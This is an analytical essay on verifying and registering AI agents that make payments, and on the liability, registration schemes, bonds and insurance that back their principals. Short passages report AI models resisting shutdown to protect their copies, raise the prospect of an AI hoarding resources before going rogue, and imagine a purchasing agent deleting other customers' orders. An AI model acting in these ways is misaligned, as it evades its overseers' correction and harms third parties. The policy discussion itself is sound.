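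That still leaves several networks with their own lists of approved agents. On 10 September, Ant International (2026) announced a shared framework with Mastercard and Visa that is meant to address this. The companies would trace each agent to a validated party, assess the agent against shared security and behavioural requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously. Each network would keep its own verification process and make its own decisions.

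Under the announcement, the validated party can be an "operator, cardholder, or business / organization". If the operator is the platform that runs the agent, the framework could trace a bad purchase to the platform without identifying the customer the agent was buying for. Naming the operator would satisfy the rule requiring an accountable principal only if the operator had also agreed to answer for the purchase.

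The three companies will do part of the work in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). They will build on a July MAS paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR covers what an agent may do, how a firm assesses a proposed action before carrying it out, and what records it keeps. The MAS paper is not regulatory guidance, so firms are not required to follow it. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, is sceptical of the companies' September announcement because it came with no specifications, governance or timeline.

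Card standards are also at an early stage. EMVCo, a technical body for card payments, released a draft framework for agent payments for public review until 30 September. EMVCo may cover know-your-agent checks and a marker for agent transactions in later publications. Until the industry agrees on a marker, a bank may receive a payment from an approved agent with no consistent sign that an agent was involved.

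In November, Daly (2026) reported two pilots of these checks in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*. In a live pilot, Visa worked with two companies that handle business invoices, BILL on the buyer's side and Billtrust on the supplier's. When an agent starts to pay an approved invoice, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

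The other pilot involved J.P. Morgan's blockchain payments unit, Kinexys, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed the balance of a euro account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency when the account needed it. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and checked each request against a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

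In both cases the businesses knew each other before any agent acted, which makes the check much easier. It is harder when the wholesaler's agent meets an unfamiliar seller, and Daly thinks the pilots are far from letting agents choose vendors and negotiate terms independently. Enthusiasm for agent payments has exceeded their use before. Davidovic and Tourpe listed OpenAI's instant checkout among the leading experiments in April, but OpenAI had withdrawn it by the June roundtable.

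### Who pays if the check is wrong

The schemes differ in who vouches for whom. None of the published descriptions settles who bears the loss when that party is mistaken.

| Scheme | Who vouches for whom | Provision for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa vouches for agents it has approved | No liability terms in Visa's introduction |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard vouches for agents in its directory | No liability terms in Lohe and Allen's account |
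| Verifiable Intent | The credential provider vouches for the cardholder, who authorises the agent | An audit trail, with dispute resolution outside the specification |
| AP2 | The user signs for the purchase and the payment | Mandates and receipts serve as evidence |
| Ant International, Mastercard and Visa framework | Each network decides which agents to accept, using shared signals | A promise of clear attribution, with no liability terms |
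| Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot | Visa's protocol authenticates the agent to Billtrust | No terms reported |
| Kinexys and Hyundai Card pilot | Hyundai Card authorises its own agent | No terms reported |

AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability. This division of labour is sensible, since a technical protocol cannot decide who ought to bear a loss. But it means that liability for a loss depends on card-network rules, contracts and each country's laws.

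Who should pay is least settled when the network makes a mistake. Suppose Visa approves a shopping agent whose developer lied about its security, and the agent takes the wholesaler's payment details and spends $4,000 with an honest supplier. The supplier checked the signature as Visa advised, but the wholesaler never authorised the purchase. Both have a reasonable complaint against the developer, who may have disappeared, and both could say that they relied on Visa's approval. A log of valid signatures would help establish these facts, but not which of them should bear the loss.

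Liability is easier to assign when the check is right but the agent spends badly within its mandate. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable thought liability was relatively clear for consumers who set a defined mandate in advance, and expected businesses to settle most other cases by contract. Davidovic and Tourpe are less confident. They cite research suggesting that unauthorised use and user negligence are hard to tell apart under current rules when an agent makes something up and sends money to the wrong place. They also advise payment networks to create dispute procedures that clearly allocate liability for AI-initiated payments.

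Banks may bear more of the liability than their share of the fault justifies. The roundtable notes record a worry that regulators can reach only the financial firms within their remit, and not the companies that supply agents and protocols. Participants compared this with crypto, where banks can be liable for fraudulent transactions. A legislator who wants accurate checks would do better to put some of the loss on whoever approved the agent, because that party is best placed to investigate the agent.

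### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that something with access to the agent's private key signed the request at about the stated time, and that the request fell within limits signed earlier with another private key. A typed card number proves considerably less. After a passed check, it would be hard for the wholesaler to deny giving the permission or for the agent's operator to deny that its key was used. But the check only proves facts about keys, and an injured supplier needs to reach a person or company with money.

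The check does not prove that the named principal controls the agent, because a thief with a copy of the private key can sign just as the agent does. *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026), an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would require both a signed grant of authority and separate proof that the authorised agent is at the other end of the connection. Even then, the credential could name a company that somebody else directs, and no signature can reveal that.

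Hadfield and colleagues point out that people can split an agent into separate versions, clone it or merge it with others, so an identifier has to record which agents it came from and what it is permitted to do. If the wholesaler runs ten copies of its purchasing agent on one key, each can place valid $5,000 orders, and a supplier may believe it is dealing with a single agent. The identifier in their proposed registry would work like a car's licence plate, showing a seller who doesn't know the agent that it has a responsible principal, without naming the principal. A seller might accept the identifier alone for a small purchase and ask to see the agent's permissions, or the principal's name, for a large one.

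A signature also doesn't prove that the principal understood the permission. The roundtable participants doubted that consumers would understand their mandates, particularly as agents move towards open-ended conversation. An instruction such as "Restock whatever we need for the spring" is difficult to turn into limits a card network can enforce. Participants feared that companies would respond with standard preset instructions, which are clearer but make the agent less useful. They mostly dismissed disclosure as a remedy because people do not read it. A business such as the wholesaler is better placed than a consumer because it already has purchasing rules that it can translate into amounts and supplier lists.

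A valid permission to spend $5,000 also doesn't show that the principal has $5,000. According to one proposal posted with the IETF, the limits in Verifiable Intent describe the transaction but leave out conditions such as whether the source of funds contains any money. The proposal would add a way to include them. This gap matters little for an ordinary card purchase, because the issuing bank decides whether to approve the charge. But the bank's approval covers only the price of the bearings. It doesn't show that the wholesaler could pay damages if the agent harmed a stranger's business while placing the order.

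The check's largest omission is the agent's judgement. An agent that has accepted a false document can still produce a genuine signature. In *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 papers, protocol documents, incident reports and other sources on agents that handle money. They found that failures can begin in an agent's reasoning or tools and then spread into payments, and that current protocols leave gaps in authorisation. They mark some of their 12 attack routes as speculative.

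Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, therefore argues that governance now depends on whether every economically important step stayed within the principal's mandate, not only on whether an account or person had authorisation. That is hard to establish when the agent relies on one company's model, another's data and a third's wallet. The mandate for the bearings would show that the final order was within its limits, but not whether the stock report behind the order was genuine.

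Some people at the roundtable thought the emphasis on agent identity was misplaced. They considered an agent to be software like any other and expected courts to hold whoever deployed it liable. This is persuasive when the deployer is obvious, as when a large merchant provides an agent to help customers on its own site and is plainly responsible for it. But it does not help a supplier who receives an order from an unfamiliar program and does not know who deployed it, which is when a KYA check adds most.

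### An agent in the customer's own session

A know-your-agent check assumes that the agent announces itself, and many agents don't. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) explains why a service may be unable to tell that an agent is present. Some agents run on remote servers and sign their requests. Others operate the user's browser or phone after the user has logged in, so the service receives the same account identity, device signals and cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in) as it would from the user. Analysing behaviour may sometimes indicate that a program is at work, but it cannot reliably establish what the user allowed.

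Existing fraud systems handle agents poorly. Lev Brodsky, the chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a server, with none of the usual signs of a human on the page, looks suspicious even when an agent is doing routine work for its owner. An agent that openly runs on a server may therefore have its payment declined, while one working in the customer's browser goes unnoticed. This gives users a reason to prefer agents that shops cannot recognise. Card networks could reverse the incentive by making payments from registered agents less likely to be declined.

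Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wants organisations to verify an agent's credentials when it presents them, and to limit important actions whether or not it presents any, rather than rely on better detection. The limits he suggests include a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A bank that caps unusual transfers at $5,000 reduces the possible loss equally for a hurried employee, a thief and a misled AI agent, without having to identify which of them made the transfer.

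This reply is convincing about limiting losses. But a request for confirmation works only if it reaches a human, so a bank should send it by a route that the agent does not operate. If the wholesaler must confirm every unusual purchase, it also loses some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. Davidovic and Tourpe mention a similar trade-off for large payments between institutions, where waiting for human approval can leave a firm short of funds when it needs them.

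Limits do not create a record of delegation. If the wholesaler's agent works through the company's ordinary online account, the supplier and the bank can both identify the wholesaler as their customer and know whom to hold responsible. The rule's central demand is therefore met as well as it would be for a human buyer. But neither has evidence that the wholesaler authorised the agent. If the wholesaler later claims that nobody approved the order, the supplier can show only that the request came from a logged-in account. Loosemore advises organisations to treat such a session as evidence that someone controlled the account, not as proof that a human acted.

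## What would a registration law oblige people to do?

The card networks keep their own lists of approved agents, and joining is voluntary. A registration law would require an entry for the agent, its provider or whoever runs it. The wholesaler would need to know what to file and what it would owe if its purchasing agent caused harm. Its suppliers would need to know whether they must check the register before accepting an order, and what they risk if they don't.

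Four proposals describe different registration systems. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes putting agents on a public register. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three tiers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes registering a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Senator Warner's office, would register the businesses and individuals that provide agents.

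| Proposal | What goes on the register | Who is liable | Who must check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | Each agent | A linked human or business, or the agent itself if lawmakers make it a legal person | Anyone who deals with the agent | Loss of registration |
| Werbach | Each agent, in one of three tiers | The deployer, with some legal protection in return for registering | No general duty | Loss of the protection or the bond |
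| Arbel and colleagues | An A-corp, its owners and its public keys | The A-corp, and its owners up to the value of their stake | Businesses and platforms that deal with agents | Shared liability, exclusion from finance, and civil or criminal penalties |
| Senator Warner's office | The agent's provider | The provider answers to a regulator, with no rule on debts to sellers | Nobody, though a platform may refuse an unregistered provider's agent | Removal from the register, and fines |

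### Registering the agent

In February 2017, well before AI agents could make purchases, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution that called for a register of some advanced robots. It also suggested making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused, but the European Commission never proposed the new status. Arbel and colleagues cite the resolution as an early suggestion that the law might hold machines themselves liable.

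Hadfield starts from the company register. A company that does business in an American state must file the name and address of someone who can receive court papers for it, so a customer with a claim can sue without first finding out who owns the company. Hadfield argues that AI agents will need an equally public and lasting identity, because a supplier who deals with one may not know who sent it.

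The contents of each entry would depend on who lawmakers think should be liable for an agent's actions. If they made the user or the developer strictly liable, the entry would have to name that human or business. If they made agents legal persons, it would have to identify the agent and its assets. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance the law will move towards legal personhood, as it did with corporations. Tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, and it is hard to justify making that individual pay for acts nobody could foresee.

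A register doesn't settle who is liable, and existing agency law is a poor guide. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a perverse incentive that Kolt identified. A principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has over the agent, so an operator could avoid liability by controlling its agent less. Kolt would instead divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and could pay for it. A register that recorded only one of them would be of limited use to a court applying his test.

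Existing AI registers serve other purposes. Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots, and that the United States has no register specifically for AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in a database before putting the systems on the market. As Blycha and colleagues point out, this leaves out every agent whose use is not on the Act's high-risk list, which is probably most agents, including those that buy bearings. Singapore's July safeguards paper is non-binding, so it creates no duty to register.

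### Registering the provider

The AI AGENT Act is mainly a competition bill. Its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. It would give users of large platforms the right to appoint an agent to shop, post or manage settings for them. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent used a platform's interface.

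A provider can be a company that offers agents to the public or a user who runs an agent only for their own benefit. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certification body it recognises would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear about whether the agent may start work before the evaluation ends.

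Under the draft bill, a software company that provides shopping agents to a million customers would have to register, but the registration clause does not require an entry for each agent or customer. No clause directly links each agent to its operator's identity, though some press accounts say the bill would do this. One source of the confusion may be the summary from Senator Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, which refers to registered agents where the bill registers providers.

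Two other clauses come closer. The FTC would have to write rules to make an agent's requests on behalf of a user verifiable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. These could eventually produce the link, but a platform might still learn only that the agent has a registered provider and a user's permission. The press description fits best when people run their own agents, because each person is then both provider and principal.

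The bill covers only large platforms, which it defines as consumer-facing services that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These could include shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services. The provider of the wholesaler's agent might therefore have to register before the agent could buy office supplies through a national retailer's interface, but would not have to register for the agent to order bearings from a specialist supplier or pay another agent in stablecoin.

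Even on a large platform, nobody would have to check whether an agent's provider has registered. The platform would be allowed to refuse an unregistered provider's agent, but no clause requires it to.

Most of the agent's duties are to its own user. It must follow the user's directions, take ordinary care, keep real-time records, and not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission. Terms of service cannot waive these duties. These duties would fill a gap that The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes: consumer protection statutes assume that a human reads the disclosures and makes an informed choice before buying. If an agent breached its duties, the FTC could remove its provider from the register and seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

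The draft would do much less for a supplier whom the agent harmed. It only sets up a group of federal agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. So the bill would do little to achieve the proposed rule's main aim, which is to ensure that a principal answers to the people its agent deals with.

None of this is law. The text Warner's office published is a discussion draft that leaves the bill number and committee blank and still has one 14-day deadline in brackets.

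### Registering a company that AIs run

An A-corp would be a legal person, like an ordinary company. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership when they set it up, and a later change of owner would take effect only once the change was on the public record. AIs would run the business without continuous human oversight.

It is difficult to know when such a company has acted. An ordinary company acts through people whose jobs and authority a court can establish, but AI agents can copy themselves, pass work to other companies' models and disappear when a task is finished. Arbel and colleagues use cryptographic keys to avoid having to identify each agent. The owner gives a managing AI a private key that controls the A-corp, and the matching public key goes into a national register. The managing AI can then issue narrower permissions to other AIs and revoke them later.

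In the wholesaler's case, one copy of the purchasing agent might have permission only to compare prices, while another could spend up to $5,000 per order on bearings until the end of the month. The three authors suggest that the register could also record these permissions. A supplier's software could then check them before accepting an order, and the $30,000 order in the earlier example would fail the check.

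The law would treat an act under a valid key as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not argue that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the subordinate. The supplier would no longer have to worry about the limits on actual and apparent authority that make agency law awkward to apply to software.

An A-corp's owners would ordinarily lose no more than they had put into it. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still reach an owner's other assets if the owner gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners who ordered wrongdoing, or who negligently built a harmful system, would also be personally liable.

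This could leave suppliers worse off than they are under present law. Suppose the wholesaler moves its purchasing agent into an A-corp with $50,000, and the agent then orders $400,000 of parts that no one else wants. Under existing contract law, the suppliers could probably claim against the wholesaler itself. With the A-corp, they would have to share $50,000 unless a court decided that it had too little capital. A cautious supplier could ask for a deposit or evidence of funds, but a stranger whom the agent harmed would have had no such chance. Arbel and colleagues say that lawmakers could expand owners' liability if experience showed that they should.

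Two governments have taken up the idea of a company for AI agents. In July, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, announced a plan to try out an "artificial intelligence company" in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial). Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay is the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai. They argue that prohibition would fail, and that a legal identity would give courts a definite party to hold responsible and liable for damages.

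On 29 May, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the A-corp's three proponents approve of the bill's rule that such a company must pay from its own assets for harm its agents cause. But the company would only have to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. They argue that with no register of keys or owners, a victim might be unable to establish which company's agent was responsible.

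### Who has to look at the register

Hadfield would enforce registration by requiring anyone who deals with an agent to check that its registration is valid. If the government revoked that registration, businesses would have to stop dealing with the agent, and it would quickly lose its economic value. Hadfield proposes a similar duty for commercial buyers of the most advanced AI models, and notes that foreign developers would also have to register to find customers.

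Arbel and colleagues would place duties on both sides of a transaction. An AI that took economically significant actions would have to do so through a registered A-corp and present its credentials. The business or platform on the other side would have to verify them. People who bought things for themselves would face no new checks.

Even without a legal requirement, some businesses would insist on dealing with A-corps, because they want somebody to sue if a deal goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough. Accident victims don't choose whom they deal with, so a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot ask for credentials first. An agent trying to avoid responsibility may present false credentials. Sometimes both parties want secrecy, as when a money launderer finds a willing seller. And an honest business may still prefer not to check, because checks cost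 money and may drive away customers, and because nobody can blame it for what it did not know.

These are good reasons for compulsion, but they support different duties. Requiring businesses to verify credentials addresses secrecy and wilful ignorance. It does not help the pedestrian, who needs the agent to be registered already and needs a way to find out afterwards which agent it was. A company that loses its place in a queue to the wholesaler's agent has the same needs. To meet them, lawmakers would have to require the agent's operator to register, and probably to keep records, whether or not anyone dealing with the agent could check its credentials.

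Arbel and colleagues suggest severe penalties because the temptation to transact anonymously is strong. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents could lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version of the law might apply only in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

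Werbach relies on incentives instead. Basic registration only assigns an agent an identifier. As Blycha and colleagues summarise the scheme, standard registration also records the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it can use and how autonomous it is, and gives the deployer legal protection in return. Full registration adds an agreed procedure for disputes and a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum. Werbach expects the records to make an insurance market possible, which would sustain the system without a government mandate. These incentives could well persuade the wholesaler to register, but are unlikely to persuade a fraudster, who gains little from limited liability if nobody can find him.

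### Privacy, small developers and large platforms

A public register of agents and their owners could reveal a lot about people's lives. If an agent booked a clinic appointment or bought a book about bankruptcy, the seller could look up its owner. Arbel and colleagues reply that the seller need not learn the owner's name. They compare the arrangement to a card payment, in which the merchant sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is, unless the law compels disclosure. But they also want changes of ownership recorded publicly, as with land. Leaving owners' names out of the credential does little for their privacy if anyone can look up who owns an A-corp. Lawmakers would have to restrict access to the ownership record to give owners the same privacy as in a card payment.

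Blycha and colleagues propose a "name-blind" register that would hold limited information and not expose the content of contracts or transactions. The licence-plate identifier in Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's article for AI Frontiers (2026) uses a similar idea. Even with the name hidden, sellers could share their records and connect all the purchases made under one identifier. An agent could avoid this by showing each seller a different identifier that only the registry could link to the others.

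The registry might also collect too much information. If sellers' software queried it before every purchase, it would build up a record of who had dealt with whom. A signed proof of registration that expired after a few hours would let sellers check an agent without contacting the registry each time, though a revocation would then take a few hours to have full effect.

Registration would burden small developers most. Under the AI AGENT Act, a hobbyist who runs an open-source agent and lets it use a large platform must register with a federal agency, while someone who uses a big company's agent need not. The hobbyist also takes on duties of care and record-keeping that make sense for a company with customers but protect nobody when the hobbyist is the agent's only user.

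The draft tries to limit costs mainly through self-attestation, which should make registration cheap. But a dishonest declaration is as easy to make as an honest one, so a supplier would have little reason to rely on these declarations. Werbach's basic tier and the lighter version of the A-corp mandate would also reduce the burden. Exempting small developers would make less sense, because a single programmer's agent can control as much money as a large company's. A threshold based on how much money the agent can spend would fit the rule's purpose better.

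Registration could also give large platforms a new way to exclude competitors. A retailer with its own shopping agent has a reason to find fault with rival agents, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how serious such conflicts can become. The AI AGENT Act would require platforms to admit agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to keep any fees in proportion to their costs and risks. Platforms with their own agents would have to give competitors functionally equivalent access. All platforms would have to file their security standards with the FTC and report their reasons whenever they refused an agent under those standards.

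A provider whose agent failed the security standards would have 14 days to correct the problem and could appeal to the FTC. But the platform could keep the agent out during those 14 days, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide the appeal. A new company could lose many of its customers while it waited.

It also matters who runs the register. Blycha and colleagues want it to be independent of every company that makes or deploys agents, so that the government doesn't have to take a company's word about its own products. They have an interest in the question because they are promoting their own registry protocol, but the argument is sound. Hadfield supports it for a different reason, which is that private registers can govern only the parties that join them, so they fragment the market and cannot help third parties. The card networks' lists have both weaknesses.

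### Is it enough to name a human?

Most of the proposed rule is about what Arbel and colleagues call *thin identity*, which ties each AI action to a human principal. They argue that the law also needs *thick identity*, which divides AIs into separate, lasting agents, each with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent that misbehaved.

Their argument begins with the limits of human control. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a solvent and careful principal cannot predict or supervise every decision an agent makes, and trying to would remove most of the benefit of delegating. Penalising that person does little to prevent the next harm. Employment law addresses the same problem by holding employees liable as well as employers. If a Walmart employee attacks someone, Walmart may have had no way to foresee it, but the employee knew what he was planning and could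 have chosen not to do it.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent can respond to penalties too, even if it is not conscious and does not feel fear. Agents already change their plans when one route becomes slow, costly or impossible. If breaking the law would cost an agent the money it needs for its task, a competent agent should take that into account.

The penalty also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If the twins share their goals and do not mind which of them succeeds, one can accept the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could relate to each other in either way. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that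 the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about the survival of their copies.

The A-corp is meant to make AIs sort themselves by their goals, because nobody can yet do this from outside. Every agent needs money and computing power, and under this scheme it would get both through an A-corp. The managing AI would have reason to share control only with AIs it trusted to pursue the same ends, since any other AI might waste the assets or incur liability. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The surviving A-corps would come to behave like single agents with consistent aims, and regulators would not have to work out how many AIs were inside each one.

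Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* gives three conditions for money to influence an agent in this way: the agent must last, must place a high value on money, and must be subject to a legal system that can credibly threaten to take it. The A-corp would last and would have assets that a court could seize. It is less certain that the AI running it would care about losing them, because the copy that places a bad order may stop running within the hour, long before a court takes anything. Selection might eventually remove A-corps with careless managers, but each one that failed would leave creditors unpaid.

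Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that a human owner might take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it up. They suggest that an owner might instead pay successful AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals, but the wholesaler seems unlikely to do this for its purchasing agent. Without such a salary, losing the A-corp's money matters mainly to an AI that wants the owner's business to succeed. Misaligned agents are a large part of the reason for wanting thick identity, but they would care about the loss only if they expected to divert the money to their own purposes.

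There is also little evidence that AIs respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected legal payoffs change. This supports the claim that models can reason about penalties, but it cannot show that an agent would refrain from profitable fraud during months of real work.

Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that they treat software as if it were human, and reply that they are only predicting behaviour and make no claim about what an AI feels. They also address the worry that an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to do as it liked, and that an A-corp would help it accumulate them. They answer that an A-corp's wealth could be seen and seized, that legal ways of getting rich would make going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending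 an orderly market. Seizure is the most concrete of these safeguards, but it works only if a court acts before the agent spends or moves the money.

The remaining objection is that A-corps could leave AIs in control of much of the economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp's proponents respond in CLS Blue Sky Blog that agents are entering these systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would at least make them visible. Governments could also tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. This is a fair reply to someone who would otherwise leave agents unregulated, but it is weaker against a law that required a registered human principal and gave AIs no company to run, because that law would also make agents visible.

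Some sceptics prefer that simpler law. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp's human owners would not make its decisions, whereas the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be human. Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, went further in 2018 and argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, saying they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues disagree and argue that A-corps would help the law prevent bad behaviour by AIs and the people who use them.

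Rajagopalan has the better case on what lawmakers should do first. A register that names an accountable human or firm is useful whatever AIs turn out to care about, while the argument for thick identity depends on motives that nobody can yet verify. But Arbel and colleagues are right that the law should be able to reach the money an agent controls. A supplier can recover from a fund that a court can seize, whether or not the threat of losing it would have deterred the agent.

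## What do bonds and compulsory insurance add to liability?

An injured stranger can use a register to find out whom to sue, and a strict liability rule could ensure that the stranger wins in court. Neither helps if the defendant has no money. Lawmakers could therefore require a principal to set money aside before its agent may transact, or to pay an insurer or another firm to cover its liability. Such a requirement can also make the principal more or less careful in running the agent.

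### A firm with little to lose

Suppose the wholesaler's agent, trying to secure scarce bearings, deletes other customers' orders from a supplier's system, much as the assistant in the gym case interfered with the waitlist. A factory that has never dealt with the wholesaler has to close for two weeks and loses $2 million. The chance of an accident like this is 2% a year. The wholesaler could pay someone $12,000 a year to review the agent's unusual actions, which would cut the chance to 1%.

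The precaution benefits society because $12,000 of care prevents an expected $20,000 of harm (1% of $2 million). But the wholesaler can lose only the $400,000 it owns, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $4,000 a year, from $8,000 to $4,000. Owners who care only about profit will skip it, even if they are sure a court would hold the company liable for the whole $2 million.

A firm in this position is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay what a court would award, so the threat of liability has little effect on it. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the harm and A the firm's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises x + p(x)A instead, so it takes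 too little care, or none if A is low enough.

The firm will also take up risky activities too readily. Without insurance, the wholesaler would run its agent if the agent was worth more than $8,000 a year to the business, even though the expected harm to others is $40,000.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence law, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would regard the review as reasonable care, paying for it would save the wholesaler the full $8,000 of expected liability, which is still less than the review's $12,000 cost. The wholesaler would need assets of more than $600,000 to have a financial reason to pay for the review under negligence law, and more than $1.2 million under strict liability. So strict liability makes it easier for the stranger to win but gives a poor principal less reason to prevent the accident.

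In the model, care takes effort rather than cash. If the wholesaler paid the $12,000 in cash, it would have only $388,000 left to lose, and the saving would rise from $4,000 to $4,120, which makes no practical difference here.

### How insurance changes the sums

The wholesaler is unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily. A fair premium, which equals expected claims and excludes the insurer's costs and profit, would be $40,000 a year without the review and $20,000 with it. Four-fifths of either premium would cover harm above $400,000, which the wholesaler would not have to pay for if it were uninsured. In Shavell's model, a firm in this position never insures if it is indifferent to risk, and insures only if its assets are large enough if it dislikes risk. Lawmakers who want such firms to have cover have to require it.

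Suppose they do, and the insurer can see whether the wholesaler reviews the agent's actions. The review now saves $20,000 in premiums and costs $12,000, so the wholesaler pays for it. Its total bill is $32,000, the same as the cost to society. The wholesaler will therefore run the agent only if the agent is worth more than that.

If the insurer can't see whether the review happens, it has to charge the same premium either way. The wholesaler then gains nothing from the review and skips it. The insurer expects this and charges $40,000. Skipping the review is an example of *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay.

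In this example the wholesaler would have skipped the review even without insurance, so moral hazard does no extra harm. But suppose an equally effective precaution cost only $3,000. An uninsured wholesaler would pay for it to save $4,000. A fully insured wholesaler would skip it if the insurer could not observe whether it was taken, so compulsory insurance would double the chance of an accident. Insurance would still do some good, because a wholesaler facing a $40,000 premium would stop using an agent worth only $10,000 a year.

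Insurers often respond to moral hazard with a deductible, which makes the policyholder bear the first part of each loss. This works poorly for a judgment-proof firm because it can't pay more than it owns. Even a $400,000 deductible would make taking care worth at most $4,000 to the wholesaler, which is enough to justify the cheap precaution but not the $12,000 review. Whether the firm takes larger precautions depends on what the insurer can observe.

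### Deposits, bonds, policies, funds and stakes

Insurance is one of several ways to back a principal's liability with money. These ways differ in whose money pays the victim and who finally bears the loss.

| Security | Who pays the victim first | Who can reclaim the money | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | Whoever holds the deposit, from the principal's own money | Nobody, since the principal has paid | The victim sues the principal for the rest |
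| Surety bond | The surety, if the principal fails to pay | The surety, from the principal | The victim sues the principal for the rest |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, from others at fault but ordinarily not from its own policyholder | The victim sues the principal for the rest |
| Pooled fund | A fund that an industry or the public pays for | The fund, from the principal, if the law allows | The victim bears the rest, unless the principal can pay |
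| Staked crypto | A program that releases tokens the principal has locked up | Nobody, since the principal has paid | The victim has to find the principal and sue |

A cash deposit cannot exceed what the principal owns. If the law required a $2 million deposit, the wholesaler could not run the agent at all, although it could afford a $20,000 premium. Shavell criticises minimum-asset rules for excluding firms that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst they might cause. A $400,000 deposit would tie up everything the wholesaler has without giving it any more to lose. It would usefully stop the owners from paying themselves the money before a victim could claim it, but it wouldn't change the decision about the review.

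A deposit therefore works partly by keeping poor principals out. This is not always bad, because the firms with the least to lose also take the least care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that a well-designed insurance requirement is always better than an asset requirement when insurers can observe care. When they can't, either may be better, and he gives an example of each.

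In the first example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. People who gain 15 from the activity should take part, and people who gain only 5 should not. A minimum-asset rule must require at least 50 to discourage the second group, since 10% of 50 is 5. That also excludes everyone who would gain 15 but owns less than 50. Compulsory insurance with a premium of 10 discourages the people who gain only 5 and lets anyone else who can afford it take part.

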